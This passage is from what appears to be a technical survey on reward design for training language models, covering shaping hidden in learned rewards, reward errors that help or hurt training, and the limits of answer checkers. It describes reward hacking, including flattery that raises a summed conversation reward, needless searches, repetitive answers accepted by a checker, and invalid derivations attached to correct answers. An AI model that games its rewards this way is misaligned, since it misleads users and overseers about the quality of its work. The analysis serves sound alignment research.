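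Dense credit may have reduced over-fitting in Koo and colleagues' first SHAP and LIME runs, but biased credit could also explain the results. A clearer test would be to train policies with sparse and dense credit on the same proxy, measure the gold reward throughout, and compare the policies both at equal proxy scores and after equal numbers of updates.

### Shaping hidden inside a learned reward

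Even unlimited, error-free preference data can't fully determine a reward, a problem called partial identifiability. Under the usual model, preferences depend only on the difference between two answers' total rewards. If a step-level reward model learns from comparisons of whole answers, step rewards of 0, 0 and 1 predict the same preferences as 5, −3 and −1, because both sets add up to 1. The two sets differ by potential-based shaping, with potentials of 0, 5, 2 and 0.

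A learned reward may therefore already contain shaping that nobody chose. This is harmless as long as training credits each step with the full reward-to-go. If it credits each step only with its own reward, the first step in the example gets 5 points for no good reason.

Even with unlimited comparisons, the learned reward could include shaping from any potential that has the same value at every starting state, and it could assign any value to transitions that never occur in the training environment. Neither changes the best policy in that environment, but a new tool or a new kind of conversation may make some of those transitions possible.

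Complete potential differences remain harmless when the transitions change, because their terms cancel whichever states come next. A reward that contains only part of a difference can be harmful. For example, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine whether scores should be higher for one prompt than for another. Suppose a reward model happens to give 2 extra points to any reply to a satisfied user. When training covers single replies, the policy can't influence the prompt, so the 2 points are only a baseline.

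Now suppose developers use the same reward model for whole conversations and add up the scores of all replies. The first reply affects the user's next message. If flattery raises the chance of a satisfied message from 50% to 90%, it adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points to the expected total, even if it makes the reply less useful. Full shaping would have subtracted the 2 points when the satisfied message arrived, but the reward model never learned to subtract them.

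Rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour are even less certain, because the reward for an action can include the average potential of the states that follow it. Suppose a search finds a useful page 90% of the time, and useful pages have a potential of 1 and all other states 0. The learned reward may give every search 0.9 points and subtract 1 point after a useful page, so the net reward from searching averages zero. If the search tool later finds useful pages only 20% of the time, each search earns a net 0.7 points on average, which gives the model a reason to search when it doesn't need to.

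### Errors that help and errors that hurt

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error in the base reward may never affect training, and that some errors help a policy reach good answers sooner. So far, we have treated such errors as harmful because they can change which policy is best, but this is an incomplete way to judge a reward.

Their argument concerns how policy-gradient training distributes probability among complete answers. In the simplest case, the logit of an answer y, which is the number the model converts into a probability, changes at the rate

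π(y) · [r(y) − V],

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A common answer that is fairly good can therefore gain ground faster than a rare answer that is excellent.

In the paper's simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. To illustrate with our own probabilities, suppose the model gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.62, so the logit of the mediocre answer grows at a rate of 0.284 and that of the best answer at 0.016. The model soon concentrates on the mediocre answer, and progress then almost stops because it rarely tries anything else. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, that answer's logit falls and the best answer becomes more likely from the start.

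Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre answer can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best answer | Harmful: the policy can learn to give the bad answer |
| A bad answer that is initially more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on it |
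| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| A very rare answer gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre answer that is initially more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

The guarantee in the fourth row holds only if the rare answers' initial probability is exponentially small in the length of training. An answer too rare to matter in a short run may become common in a long one, so the guarantee is consistent with the evidence on over-optimisation.

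The beneficial error still ranks the best answer highest, so it doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can change training time a lot. Müller and Kudenko's shifted potentials had a similar effect on learning speed. But exact shaping with the full reward-to-go doesn't change the expected gradient, so it can't prevent this kind of stall except by chance, through noise. Preventing the stall requires changing the reward itself.

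Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the gold standard. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the largest gain, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4. This agrees with Raychev and colleagues' finding that accuracy is a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness in training.

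Another experiment tested partial credit. Each prompt had two formatting requirements, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model received either half a point for each one it met or a full point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at first, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked. Without partial credit, a model that almost never gives a fully correct answer has little to learn from.

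The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a reward only for complete answers. Shang and colleagues leave process rewards to future work. *Can RLHF Be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers some further support, with a method that uses imperfect reward models so that online training needs fewer samples.

### Answer checkers and what they miss

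In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned base reward with a rule, such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests. Pan and colleagues note that slightly rewording a text can substantially change a reward model's score. A checker that reads only the final answer is unaffected by the wording of the derivation, so a policy can't raise its reward by writing more persuasively.

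Checkers still measure only part of what people want. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematical checkers usually ignore intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that unit tests never cover every case. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues' checker began to accept long, repetitive answers, and accuracy dropped soon afterwards.

Unsound reasoning can also lead to a right answer. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and receives full reward. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3, so training on many problems discourages it. But training doesn't discourage a model from recalling the right answer and writing an invalid derivation to go with it, because the answer is correct every time.

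A process reward model might detect the invalid derivation, but exact shaping would cancel its scores. To reward sound reasoning, designers have to include it in the base reward, for example by giving a point only when the answer is correct and the step scorer accepts every line. The base reward then depends partly on a learned model again, and the policy can learn to produce faulty steps that the scorer accepts. Such steps were still common after Agrawal and colleagues' repair.

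Machine-checked proofs largely avoid this trade-off because Lean checks every step by rule. The main remaining gap is between the formal statement and the problem people meant to pose.
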